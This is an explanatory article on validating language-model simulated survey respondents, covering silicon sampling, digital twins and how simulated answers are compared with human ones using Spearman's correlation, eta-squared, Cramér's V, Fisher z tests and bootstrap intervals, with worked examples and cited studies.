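# Validating LLM-simulated survey respondents: demographic correlations, automated judges and human raters

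## What simulated survey respondents are and what they must reproduce

A simulated survey respondent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that answers a questionnaire as if it were a particular person or kind of person. A researcher gives the model a description of a person and a survey question, then records the output as that person's answer. By repeating this with a few thousand descriptions, the researcher gets a few thousand answers, which can be tabulated like the results of an ordinary poll. Social scientists call building a whole sample this way silicon sampling.

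Simulated survey respondents are attractive mostly because they cost less than real ones. According to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a report from the survey company Verasight, only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them, and surveys have become more expensive as a result. A language model can quickly fill in the same questionnaire thousands of times. But its answers are useful only to the extent that they match those of real people, and they can match in one respect but differ greatly in another.

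### From profile to sample

The description of the person is the profile. It goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the question and its answer options follow. An invented example:

> You are a 58-year-old woman. You live in Ohio, left school at 18 and work part-time in a pharmacy. A proposed law would raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. Do you (1) strongly oppose it, (2) somewhat oppose it, (3) neither oppose nor support it, (4) somewhat support it or (5) strongly support it? Reply with one number.

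If the model outputs a 4, the researcher records it as one row in the data file and moves on to the next profile, perhaps a 23-year-old man in Texas. The five options form an ordered answer scale, running from less support to more. Respondents can therefore be ranked by their answers, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and then draws one, so the same prompt may produce a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. Some researchers take a single draw per profile, while others read the probabilities of the options directly from the model or instruct it to write them out. Morris and colleagues had the model write out probabilities for a synthetic poll. They drew 1,000 profiles from individual census records, each with an age, sex, race, education, income and place of residence. Census records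 don't include political opinions, so they used statistical models trained on about 15,000 earlier interviews to fill in a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of the economy and news habits. For every profile, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability of each answer to each of 16 questions. Finally, they applied survey weights, which count people from under-represented groups more heavily so that the make-up of the sample matches that of the population.

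In another method, the model answers in free text, which software then converts into a rating. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes one version, which the consultancy PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The software uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) to compare each reply with reference statements for the points on the rating scale. It then distributes the reply across the scale, giving more weight to points whose statements are more similar to it.

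### What goes into a profile

The shortest profiles contain only demographics, such as age, sex, ethnicity, education, region and perhaps political party. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". Such a profile describes a type of person, so two real people with the same traits get the same prompt.

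A longer kind of profile lists a real person's answers to earlier surveys. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset made for this purpose, contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions each. The third kind is an interview transcript. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, whose work Anthis and colleagues review, interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours apiece and put each transcript into the prompt.

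Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, reserve the term "digital twin" for simulations that draw on a specific individual's past answers, interviews or other personal data. Industry usage is looser. The Verasight poll's simulated respondents are also called digital twins, although their profiles combine a stranger's census record with opinions that a statistical model predicted. Only a profile of a real respondent can be tested against that person's own answers. Varying how much the profile contains also helps with testing. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) sets out a full profile, a summary, a demographics-only version and an empty one. The answers to the empty profile show what the model produces without any information about the person.

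### Four things that can match or fail

Any test needs a reference sample of real people who answered the same questions. The best are probability samples, for which the pollster selects people at random from the whole population. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) drew its February 2026 sample from a standing panel of randomly selected adults. Of the 5,854 people sampled, 5,119 took part, for a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Even then, the response rate falls to 3 percent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Opt-in samples consist of people who volunteer, usually online and for small payments. They are cheaper but easier to cheat. Pew Research Center points out that one person could in principle run several automated accounts and answer hundreds of surveys a day. Some of the difference between a simulation and an opt-in sample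 may therefore come from flaws in the human sample.

The easiest thing to compare between simulated and real respondents is the answer distribution, the share of respondents who choose each option. Another is the demographic association, such as whether older people support a law more than younger people do, and by how much. If the trait and the answer are both ordered, this association can be expressed with Spearman's correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. A separate test compares each simulated answer with the answer of the person it represents.

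An invented example shows how much these can differ. A hundred younger and a hundred older people say whether they support a law, and three simulations each produce an answer for each person.

| | Younger in favour | Older in favour | All in favour | Age gap | Individuals matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 40 points | |
| Age ignored | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
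| Right shares, random people | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 40 points | 58% |
| Everyone follows the group majority | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 100 points | 70% |

All three simulations get the total exactly right. The one that ignores age loses the link between age and opinion, an error that a pollster who checked only the total would miss. The simulation with the right shares also reproduces the age gap, but it assigns answers at random within each group, so on average it matches just 58 percent of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The simulation in the last row produces an age gap of 100 points when the real one is 40, but it matches the most individuals, because predicting each group's majority answer is the best way to guess a single person's answer when age is all one knows. Tuning a system for individual accuracy alone may therefore make its demographic associations worse.

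Even a good simulation won't match an individual's answers perfectly, because people change their minds, misread questions and tick boxes carelessly. Test-retest consistency, the agreement between a person's answers on two occasions, sets a ceiling for the simulation. If people repeat 80 percent of their own answers after two weeks, a simulation that matches 72 percent has reached 90 percent of that ceiling. Published figures often report this ratio, and a reader who mistakes it for the share of answers matched will overestimate the simulation's accuracy.

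The fourth thing simulated respondents must reproduce is the wording of free-text answers. These answers have no options to count, so a rater has to decide whether two differently phrased replies express the same opinion. The rater can be a person who scores the replies using a written rubric, or an automated judge, which is a second language model with the same rubric in its prompt. Free-text scores are hard to interpret unless someone has tested whether human raters and the automated judge are equally strict.

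### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) coined the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*, which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They thought of bias in a language model as many slants, one for each kind of person whose writing had gone into the training text, while most discussion treated it as a single slant that engineers ought to remove. They reasoned that the right profile could call up the matching slant. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those within human groups, so the standard included associations from the beginning.

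Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test"). Readers should also be able to infer the main traits in the profile from the answer (backward continuity). The answer should follow naturally from the profile in form, tone and content (forward continuity). The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in comparable human data (pattern correspondence). The researchers set no numerical threshold for any of these and asked instead for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups.

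The sampling method itself answers an objection about who writes on the internet. Let *V* be a vote and *B* a backstory, their word for a profile. The overall share of a vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

By default, a model generates backstories in proportions that reflect its training text. Silicon sampling instead takes the mix of backstories, P(B), from a real national survey and uses the model only for P(V | B), the vote given the backstory. This corrects a skewed mix of people but not the model's errors about how a given group votes.

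The first of their three studies used human raters. An earlier survey had asked Americans for four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. The team wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent and had GPT-3 supply the words. They then hired 2,873 people through an online survey platform to evaluate 7,675 lists from both sources without telling them which was which. The raters took 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's for human, a difference well within chance. They also judged the contents similar, finding that 72.6 percent of human lists and 66.8 percent of GPT-3's mentioned personality traits, and that 38.6 and 39.9 percent were extreme. When the raters guessed the writer's own party, they were right for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of GPT-3's, where blind guessing among three options would give 33 percent. GPT-3's lists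 therefore did reflect the person in the profile, but less strongly than the human lists reflected their writers.

This test measured whether the simulated lists were plausible. No rater compared a simulated list with the list of the person it stood for, so a model that gave every Republican some other Republican's words could have passed. The result is good evidence that GPT-3 wrote like the right sort of person, but it doesn't show whether the simulated lists matched those of the individuals they stood for.

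The other two studies used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. In one, the backstory covered up to ten items, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, and GPT-3 completed a sentence about whom the person had voted for. Its average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, compared with 0.404 among the real respondents. For Donald Trump it was 0.432 compared with 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 compared with 0.412 in 2020, which was after the training text ended. The correlation between simulated and reported votes, using a measure designed for yes-or-no variables, was at least 0.90 in all three years. Agreement was poor for independents who lean to neither party. This suggests that much of the success came from knowing the respondent's party, since most Americans vote for the party they name. A rule could use the same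 fact without a language model.

For the remaining study, the team gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven of twelve questions and had it predict the other, repeating this for each question. They measured how strongly each pair of questions was linked using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and suits answers with no natural order. The human and simulated values differed by 0.026 on average. That is a close match, but every simulated pair included one real human answer, which makes the task easier than inventing a whole respondent. Argyle and colleagues said explicitly that they did not expect or evaluate matches for individuals.

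Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, reports that the paper had more than 1,300 citations by 2025, and repeats its twelve-question design to test whether a researcher's choice of settings changes the agreement. Researchers still apply the original paper's vocabulary to models newer than GPT-3. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) evaluates GPT-5.4 for algorithmic fidelity, and distinguishes recovering population averages from recovering associations.

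### Who uses simulated respondents in 2026

Companies use simulated respondents to test products, brands and messages. The best-funded supplier is Simile, a Palo Alto start-up that raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. The consultancy Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront are also clients. Simile puts its accuracy at 85 to 99 percent, but that range means little unless we know which of the four kinds of agreement it refers to.

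The decision being made determines whether simulated respondents need to agree with real people at the group level or the individual level. Colgate-Palmolive's work with PyMC Labs covered 57 surveys on ideas for personal-care products and mainly needed to rank the products correctly, which requires only group-level agreement. A bank that chooses an offer for each customer needs something closer to individual-level agreement. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes one such bank's trial with about 330,000 customers. Response rates rose for two kinds of offer when AI twins helped to personalise the messages, but the comparison did not separate the effect of the AI from that of the rest of the new process.

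Pollsters disagree about whether to use simulated respondents. Gallup is studying simulated responses with Simile and validating the method independently (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*). Simile advertises a platform anchored in Gallup's probability panel. Ipsos is building and validating panels of digital twins with a Stanford laboratory. YouGov already sells answers from digital twins of its own panel members for one-off research projects, but tells clients that the twins cannot replace tracking studies, which follow opinion over time. Pew Research Center refuses to use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

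Part of that division is about what a poll is. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, points out that a forecaster may use any model that works and need not talk to anyone, whereas a measurement must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified. Morris and colleagues likewise class synthetic samples as predictions of opinion. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tested this boundary in election research, examining in *Polling Without People* whether silicon samples could mimic human respondents in polling before the US midterms.

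Political campaigns are interested in simulated focus groups. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whom Karpas (2026) interviewed for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, opposes using them to learn how voters make sense of politics. He accepts them for testing a message or a stance when the decision is small and reversible, but never for a decision such as whether to enter an alliance with another party.

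Academic researchers mostly favour a similar restraint. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility is worse than a false alarm. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate", in which researchers use the simulation to help choose a hypothesis or a design and then collect the evidence from people. It is riskier to validate a simulation on one set of questions and then trust it on another for which no human answers exist, because agreement on the first set does not guarantee agreement on the second.

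## Spearman's correlation between a demographic trait and an answer

The invented poll in the previous section measured the link between age and opinion as a gap between younger and older people. A gap is easy to read, but it treats everyone within a group as the same age, and it changes with the age cut-off. Spearman's correlation, or ρ (rho), uses every respondent's exact age. It also suits answer scales because it depends only on the order of the answers.

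To compute it, a researcher replaces each age with its rank, starting from 1 for the youngest person, and each answer with its rank, starting from 1 for the lowest answer. ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of these two lists of ranks:

ρ = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[ Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ]

Rᵢ is the age rank of person *i*, Sᵢ is the same person's answer rank, and R̄ and S̄ are the average ranks. When older people tend to give higher answers, most of the products in the numerator are positive, and so is ρ. When they tend to give lower answers, ρ is negative.

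On a five-point scale, many people give the same answer, and they all get the average of the ranks they would otherwise have taken up. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a statistics textbook for actuaries, calculates this shared rank from counts. It adds 1 to the number of people who gave the answer, halves the result, and then adds the number of people who gave a lower answer. If 200 people choose option 1 and 300 choose option 2, everyone who chose option 2 gets the rank (300 + 1)/2 + 200 = 350.5.

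### The calculation for eight people

Suppose eight people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and a language model answers it once for each of their profiles.

| Age | Age rank | Human answer | Its rank | Simulated answer | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 29 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 35 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 41 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 48 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
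| 56 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 63 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 71 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The average rank in every list is 4.5. The 22-year-old's rank is 3.5 below average for age and 1 below average for the human answer, and the product of these two deviations is 3.5. The eight products for the human answers add up to 19.5. The squared deviations add up to 42 for age and 39 for the human answers, so ρ = 19.5 / √(42 × 39) = 0.48. For the simulated answers, the products add up to 37.5 and the squared deviations also add up to 37.5, so ρ = 37.5 / √(42 × 37.5) = 0.94. The average answers are close, at 3.4 for the people and 3.1 for the simulation.

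Many textbooks also give a shortcut, in which *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks and *n* is the number of people:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n³ − n)

The shortcut is correct only if there are no ties. It assumes that each list's squared deviations add up to 42, the largest possible total for eight people, but ties lower that total. For the human answers, the shortcut gives 0.50 instead of 0.48. This error is small, but it grows with the number of ties. If all eight people had answered 3, they would all share the rank 4.5, and the shortcut would still give 0.50 even though the answers had nothing to do with age. The full formula would give zero divided by zero, so the correlation would be undefined. The standard functions in R and in Python's SciPy library use the full formula.

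### What the same ρ can hide

If every human answer were one point lower, the order of the answers would not change, so ρ would still be 0.48, but the mean would fall from 3.4 to 2.4. If answers of 4 and 5 count as support for a policy, support would fall from four of the eight people to one. A simulation could therefore reproduce a demographic association exactly and still be badly wrong about how popular the policy is.

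Gaps between groups have the same weakness. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) found an example in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*. They had three models answer three questions about loneliness as younger or older adults in four European countries, then compared the scores with those from a 2022 survey, on a scale from 3 to 9. In France, younger adults averaged 5.05 in the survey and older adults 4.06, while DeepSeek V4 Flash produced averages of 4.34 and 3.40. Both simulated averages were about 0.7 points too low, so the gap between them was nearly right.

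ρ is also unaffected by how far the answers spread out, as long as their order doesn't change. On a scale from 0 to 100, real answers might rise steadily from 10 among the youngest people to 90 among the oldest, and simulated ones from 48 to 52. Both would have a ρ of 1. Language models do tend to produce answers that are too similar. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions as 1,271 residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real residents.

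Simulated answers that vary too little among people of similar age can raise ρ even when the gap between age groups is right. In the eight-person example, the four older people answer 1.25 points higher on average than the four younger ones in both the human and the simulated data. The simulated ρ is nearly twice as high only because the simulated answers rise steadily with age, while the human answers go up and down. A ρ that is too high may therefore mean that answers differ too much between groups or too little within them. Reporting the gap and the spread within groups next to ρ shows which has happened.

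A curve in the relationship lowers ρ only if it changes direction. If support rises quickly up to the age of 40 and slowly after that, ρ is as high as it would be for a straight line. But if the answers run 5, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 from the youngest person to the oldest, ρ is exactly 0, even though age determines the answer almost completely. Loneliness may follow a curve like this. Li and colleagues cite a German study that found elevated loneliness among both young adults and the very old. A table of averages by age band would show the pattern.

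Ties also limit how high ρ can go. In the example, the simulated answers never fall as age rises, but their ρ is only 0.94 because some people of different ages share an answer. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) warns that ρ can mislead because its attainable range depends on how the answers are distributed. On a yes-or-no question with an even split, the correlation with age cannot exceed 0.87 in a large sample. If 90 percent of people say yes, the limit is 0.52. So if a simulation has the wrong share of yes answers, its ρ will have a different limit from the human one, which may account for part of any difference between the two.

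### Four correlations with the same name

Papers on simulated respondents often report a Spearman or Pearson "correlation with humans". The phrase can refer to several calculations, and whether a value of 0.7 is remarkable or unimpressive depends on which calculation the paper used.

| Numbers compared | One pair for each | A high value means that |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and answer in one sample | respondent | answers rise steadily with the trait |
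| Simulated and human answer | respondent | the simulation separates people who answer high from people who answer low |
| Simulated and human average | group, product or question | the simulation puts the averages in the right order |
| Automated judge's and human rater's score | reply or model scored | the judge and the rater order the replies or models alike |

A simulated correlation between a trait and an answer should be judged by how close it is to the correlation among real people, not by its size. In the example, the real value is 0.48, so a simulated ρ of 0.94 is as far off as a ρ of 0.02 would be. A demographic association is exaggerated when it is stronger among simulated respondents than among real ones.

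The eight simulated answers have a correlation of 0.42 with the eight human ones. That is lower than the 0.48 between age and the human answers, so ranking these people by age would have done slightly better. Correlations across individuals are usually low. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports an average of 0.20 over 164 outcomes, even with the full profiles. It also notes that Joon Sung Park's team, which built its profiles from long interviews, reported a much higher figure but calculated it across questions for each participant. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "honesty matters" than with "taxes are too low", so a model that gave every person the same typical answers would score well across questions without distinguishing one person from another.

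Averages are easier to match than individual answers because individual differences cancel out. Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions before the survey of Baltimore residents began, so the results could not have been in GPT-4.1's training data. Across the 22 questions, simulated and real averages had a ρ of 0.71. Half of the predicted averages were within 0.06 of the real ones on the 0-to-1 scale, but some were far off. For example, the simulated average for how often people walk corresponded to a few times a week, and the real one to a few times a month.

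The same team also ranked the questions by how much two groups' answers differed. For city and county residents, the simulated and real differences had a ρ of 0.88, so the simulation predicted very well which questions would divide the two groups. It was still wrong about particular questions. For example, it predicted almost no difference in how long the two groups keep their windows open (0.07 standard deviations), but city residents actually kept them open longer, by 0.41 standard deviations. For conservatives and liberals, ρ was only 0.08, partly because most questions were about local, everyday matters on which the two groups hardly differ, so there was little to rank.

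Scores from automated judges and human raters can correlate but still differ widely. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.60 between automated and human scores for a handful of models, but the scores were 0.91 points apart on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. With so few models, a ρ of that size could also easily arise by chance. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had several language models rate simulated interview answers for naturalness, style and consistency, and report high agreement with human raters. But even perfect agreement on those qualities would not show that an answer expressed the real interviewee's opinion.

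### Traits with and without an order

Researchers can rank people by age, income or education, but race and region have no natural order. If a data file codes the Northeast as 1, the Midwest as 2, the South as 3 and the West as 4, software will still compute a ρ between region and opinion, but renumbering the regions would change the result. A trait with only two categories is an exception, because swapping the codes just reverses the sign of ρ.

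Ordered variables also need care. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, codes "very happy" as 1 and "not too happy" as 3, so a positive ρ between age and this answer would mean that older people are less happy. The European loneliness survey codes "prefer not to say" as 999, so these refusals would rank as the loneliest answers if they were left in the data. Li and colleagues removed them from both the human and the simulated data. Education categories such as "other qualification" have no clear place in the order, so the researcher has to drop them or assign them one before looking at the results.

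For a trait without an order, one alternative is eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = Σ nⱼ (ȳⱼ − ȳ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

The numerator is the sum over all groups of the squared distance between the group's average answer ȳⱼ and the overall average ȳ, multiplied by the number of people in the group, nⱼ. The denominator is the sum of the squared distances between each individual answer yᵢ and ȳ. η² is 0 when all groups have the same average, and 1 when everyone within a group gives the same answer but the groups differ.

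Eta-squared treats the answer codes as ordinary numbers, so the answers need an order even though the trait doesn't. Cramér's V, which Argyle and colleagues used for pairs of survey questions, works when neither has one. It starts from a table of groups by answer options and compares the observed count O in each cell with the count E that would appear if all groups answered alike:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

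V = √[ χ² / (n × (k − 1)) ]

Here *n* is the number of respondents and *k* is the number of groups or the number of options, whichever is smaller.

Suppose two regions have 100 people each, and 70 people in the north and 30 in the south support a law. With support coded as 1 and opposition as 0, the regional averages are 0.7 and 0.3 and the overall average is 0.5. The numerator of η² is 100 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.2² = 8 and the denominator is 200 × 0.5² = 50, so region explains 16 percent of the variation. If the regions answered alike, each of the four cells in the region-by-answer table would hold 50 people. Each count differs from that by 20, so χ² = 4 × 20²/50 = 32 and V = √(32/200) = 0.40. Both results describe the same 40-point gap. V equals the square root of η² whenever there are two groups and two options, but not in general, so a simulated η² should never be compared with a human V.

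*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares simulated and real respondents using η² only for questions with ordered answers and V for all questions. This guards against the objection that a result depends on how the options were numbered.

Neither measure has a sign, so the group averages have to be checked as well. If a simulation put 30 supporters in the north and 70 in the south when the human survey had the reverse, its η² and V would still match the human values. Both measures can also be above zero by chance. If a trait with *k* groups is unrelated to the answers, the expected η² in a sample of *n* people is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.06 for seven political categories and 100 respondents. Chen and colleagues had the models answer for about 100 people per question but took the human values from the full surveys, which had thousands of respondents. Small differences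 between their simulated and human values may therefore reflect sample size, but large ones cannot.

### Survey weights and other traits

Survey weights affect associations as well as averages. A weight of 2 means a respondent counts as two people with the same traits and answer. The weighted average is Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is person *i*'s weight, and a weighted ρ applies these weights to both the ranks and the sums. If each simulated respondent is a copy of a real one, it should have that person's weight. Otherwise the two samples represent different populations, and their correlations may differ for that reason alone.

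Unequal weights make estimates less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. In the loneliness survey, the 219 young adults from Poland had an effective sample size of 93. The weights may still make little difference to the association itself. Chen and colleagues recalculated their human η² values with the official weights of two large surveys, and none changed by more than 0.007.

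A correlation between age and an answer may really be due to another trait. Older people have had less schooling on average in many countries, so an opinion that depends on education will also correlate with age. A partial correlation removes the part that a third trait accounts for. For age *a*, answer *y* and education *e* it is

ρ(a,y | e) = [ρ(a,y) − ρ(a,e) × ρ(y,e)] / √[ (1 − ρ(a,e)²) × (1 − ρ(y,e)²) ]

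Suppose that age and the answer correlate at 0.30, age and education at −0.40, and education and the answer at −0.50. The partial correlation between age and the answer, controlling for education, is (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.84 × 0.75) = 0.13, so education accounts for more than half of the apparent effect of age. To control for several traits at once, researchers usually fit a regression, which estimates the contribution of each trait while holding the others constant.

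A simulation can match the plain correlation but not the adjusted one, for instance if its answers depend on age where real people's answers depend on education. Li and colleagues cite regressions by Bisbee and colleagues (2024) in which the links between traits and simulated answers often differed from those in the human survey, sometimes in direction. The plain correlation is enough to describe how age groups differ. Predicting what would happen if education levels changed requires the adjusted correlation, and the profile must then include education.

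### Comparing simulated with published correlations

Many studies publish their correlations but not the individual answers behind them. Researchers can still give the same questionnaire to simulated respondents and compare the coefficients. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark of 30 tests drawn from 15 earlier studies of how people think about online security and privacy. Four tests compare attitudes, eleven compare behaviour in experiments, and fifteen, called coherence tests, compare relationships between variables.

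Four of the coherence tests use Spearman's correlation to compare answers with other answers. They relate people's attitudes to security, measured with six questions, to their intended security habits, impulsivity and two kinds of confidence in their own abilities. For age, gender, education and income, the team instead split the respondents into two groups, such as people under 40 and people of 40 or over, and compared Welch's *t*, the difference between the group averages divided by its standard error. Because *t* grows with the sample size, they simulated as many people as the original study had. It also grows when the answers within each group are too similar, so halving the spread doubles *t* even if the gap between the averages is exactly right.

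A coherence score depends on the distance between the simulated value *x* and the published value *x\**:

score = 100 × (1 − |x − x\*| / τ), or 0 if this is negative

The tolerance τ is 0.5 for correlations and 2 for *t*. In the team's hypothetical example, a published correlation of 0.45 and a simulated one of 0.30 give a score of 70. A simulated correlation of 0.60 would also score 70, so the score doesn't distinguish a weakened association from an exaggerated one. The score is also lenient when the published correlation is weak. If the published correlation is 0.10, a simulated correlation of zero scores 80, and one of −0.10, which has the wrong sign, still scores 60.

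The team tested twelve models from 2025, using profiles that ranged from four demographic facts to a short biography written for the particular test. Averaged over all 30 tests, the models scored between 50 (GPT-4.1) and 64 (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), and larger or newer models did not reliably score higher. On the coherence tests, the average score was 59 but the median was 76, because the scores fell into two clusters. Simulations tended either to preserve a relationship fairly well or to lose it altogether. For a test of a single correlation, a score of 76 means an error of 0.12.

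Changing the type of profile moved the average attitude score by 17 points but the average coherence score by just over one. The researchers suggest that a shift in everyone's answers leaves the relationships between them intact, just as lowering every answer by one point left ρ unchanged in the eight-person example. A prompt describing how people weigh convenience against risk raised coherence scores by an average of 3.4 points but lowered attitude scores by 1.9 in the four models that received it. The coherence average combines the four demographic comparisons with eleven tests of other relationships, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model gets the effect of age or income right.

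## Testing simulated correlations against human ones

Comparing a simulated correlation with a published coefficient shows roughly how far off the simulation is. Researchers who also have the individual answers behind that coefficient can run a stricter test by having the model answer as the same people who took part.

### From profiles to two lists of coefficients

Before the model produces any answers, the researcher needs to write down which questions and traits the test will cover and how large a difference would count as a failure. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to try several prompts and report the one that agrees best with the human data. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) fixed their comparisons, statistical corrections and scoring weights before they ran the first of 37 models, and they disclosed the two measures they added later.

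The model then answers each question once for every real respondent's profile. Both samples contain the same ages, incomes and levels of education, so any difference in ρ must come from the answers. When a real respondent skipped a question, the researcher leaves out the simulated answer too. Four ordered traits and 25 questions give 100 human correlations and 100 simulated ones.

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, show how to compare two such lists. They correlate pairs of psychological questionnaires, such as a personality test and an empathy scale, but the same comparison works for correlations between a demographic trait and an answer. For each pair, three open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 40 real people's answers to one questionnaire and answered the other in the role of each person. The human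 correlations came from a panel of 2,058 people.

| Comparison over 139 pairs | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Share of correlations with the right sign | 83 to 87% |
| Pearson correlation between the two lists | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| Spearman correlation between the two lists | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Average absolute error | 0.19 to 0.32 |

The models mostly got the direction right, but their errors were large. Among the 75 pairs of questionnaires on distantly related subjects, the human correlations had a standard deviation of 0.15, and the models' average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.30. Guessing the average human correlation for every pair would have come closer. Part of the error is chance, because correlations among just 40 people vary so much that even a perfect simulation would have missed by about 0.13 on average.

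A high correlation between the lists does not rule out exaggeration. If every simulated correlation were three times as strong as the human one, the lists would still correlate perfectly and every sign would be right. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) therefore also reports the root-mean-square error, which measures how large the differences are. To check for exaggeration, the researcher can subtract the absolute value of each human ρ from that of the simulated ρ and average the results. A positive average means that the simulation exaggerates. Sign agreement is worth counting only where the human correlation is clearly different from zero, since otherwise its sign is partly due to chance.

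Researchers also need to repeat the test when they change models. On a smaller set of 14 pairs, Lee and Wang found that two older releases of Meta's Llama each got 13 signs right and the newest got 10. Fourteen pairs are too few to rank the releases, but the result gives no reason to assume that an update helps.

### The margin of error of a difference

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds a ρ of 0.10 between age and an answer, while 1,000 simulated respondents with unrelated profiles have a ρ of 0.35. Correlations can't go beyond 1 or −1, so their sampling errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. The Fisher transformation stretches the scale so that the errors become roughly symmetrical and about equally large everywhere:

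z = ½ ln[ (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) ]

A ρ of 0.10 becomes a z of 0.100, and a ρ of 0.35 becomes a z of 0.365. For Pearson correlations, the variance of z is about 1/(n − 3), which the CBU statistics Wiki of a Cambridge research unit uses in its test for independent samples. Rank correlations vary slightly more, and *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses (1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3) for them. This gives a standard error of √(1.005/997 + 1.061/997) = 0.0455 for the difference. The two z values differ by 0.265, or 5.8 standard errors, far more than chance could plausibly produce. Converted back to correlations, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.04 to 0.16 for the people and 0.29 to 0.40 for the simulation.

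This calculation assumes that the two samples are independent. If the model answers for the same 1,000 people, both correlations use the same ages, and people who give high answers may also have high simulated answers. An unusual mix of people then tends to shift both correlations in the same direction, so some of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

A paired bootstrap accounts for this. A computer draws 1,000 people at random from the sample of 1,000, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. Each person's age, own answer and simulated answer stay together. The computer calculates both correlations and the difference between them, then repeats the draw a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of these differences form the confidence interval. If human and simulated answers correlate at 0.20, the gap in the example is about 6.4 standard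 errors instead of 5.8. When one analysis pools several questions, the draw should keep all of a person's answers together, as Chen and colleagues do to check their comparisons of models with baselines.

The bootstrap accounts for variation from sampling people, but not from the wording of the prompt. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė presented the profiles as a paragraph instead of a list, and left out two details, the new ranking of the models correlated with the old one at only ρ = 0.51. Researchers should therefore try several wordings and report the range of results.

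### Large samples, small samples and many tests

With 100,000 simulated respondents, which a researcher can easily produce, a ρ of 0.01 is 3.2 standard errors from zero and statistically significant, even though age accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the variation in the ranks. Extra simulated respondents don't make up for a small human sample. In the example with 1,000 people, an infinite number of simulated respondents would only reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.046 to 0.032, because the remaining error comes from the human survey.

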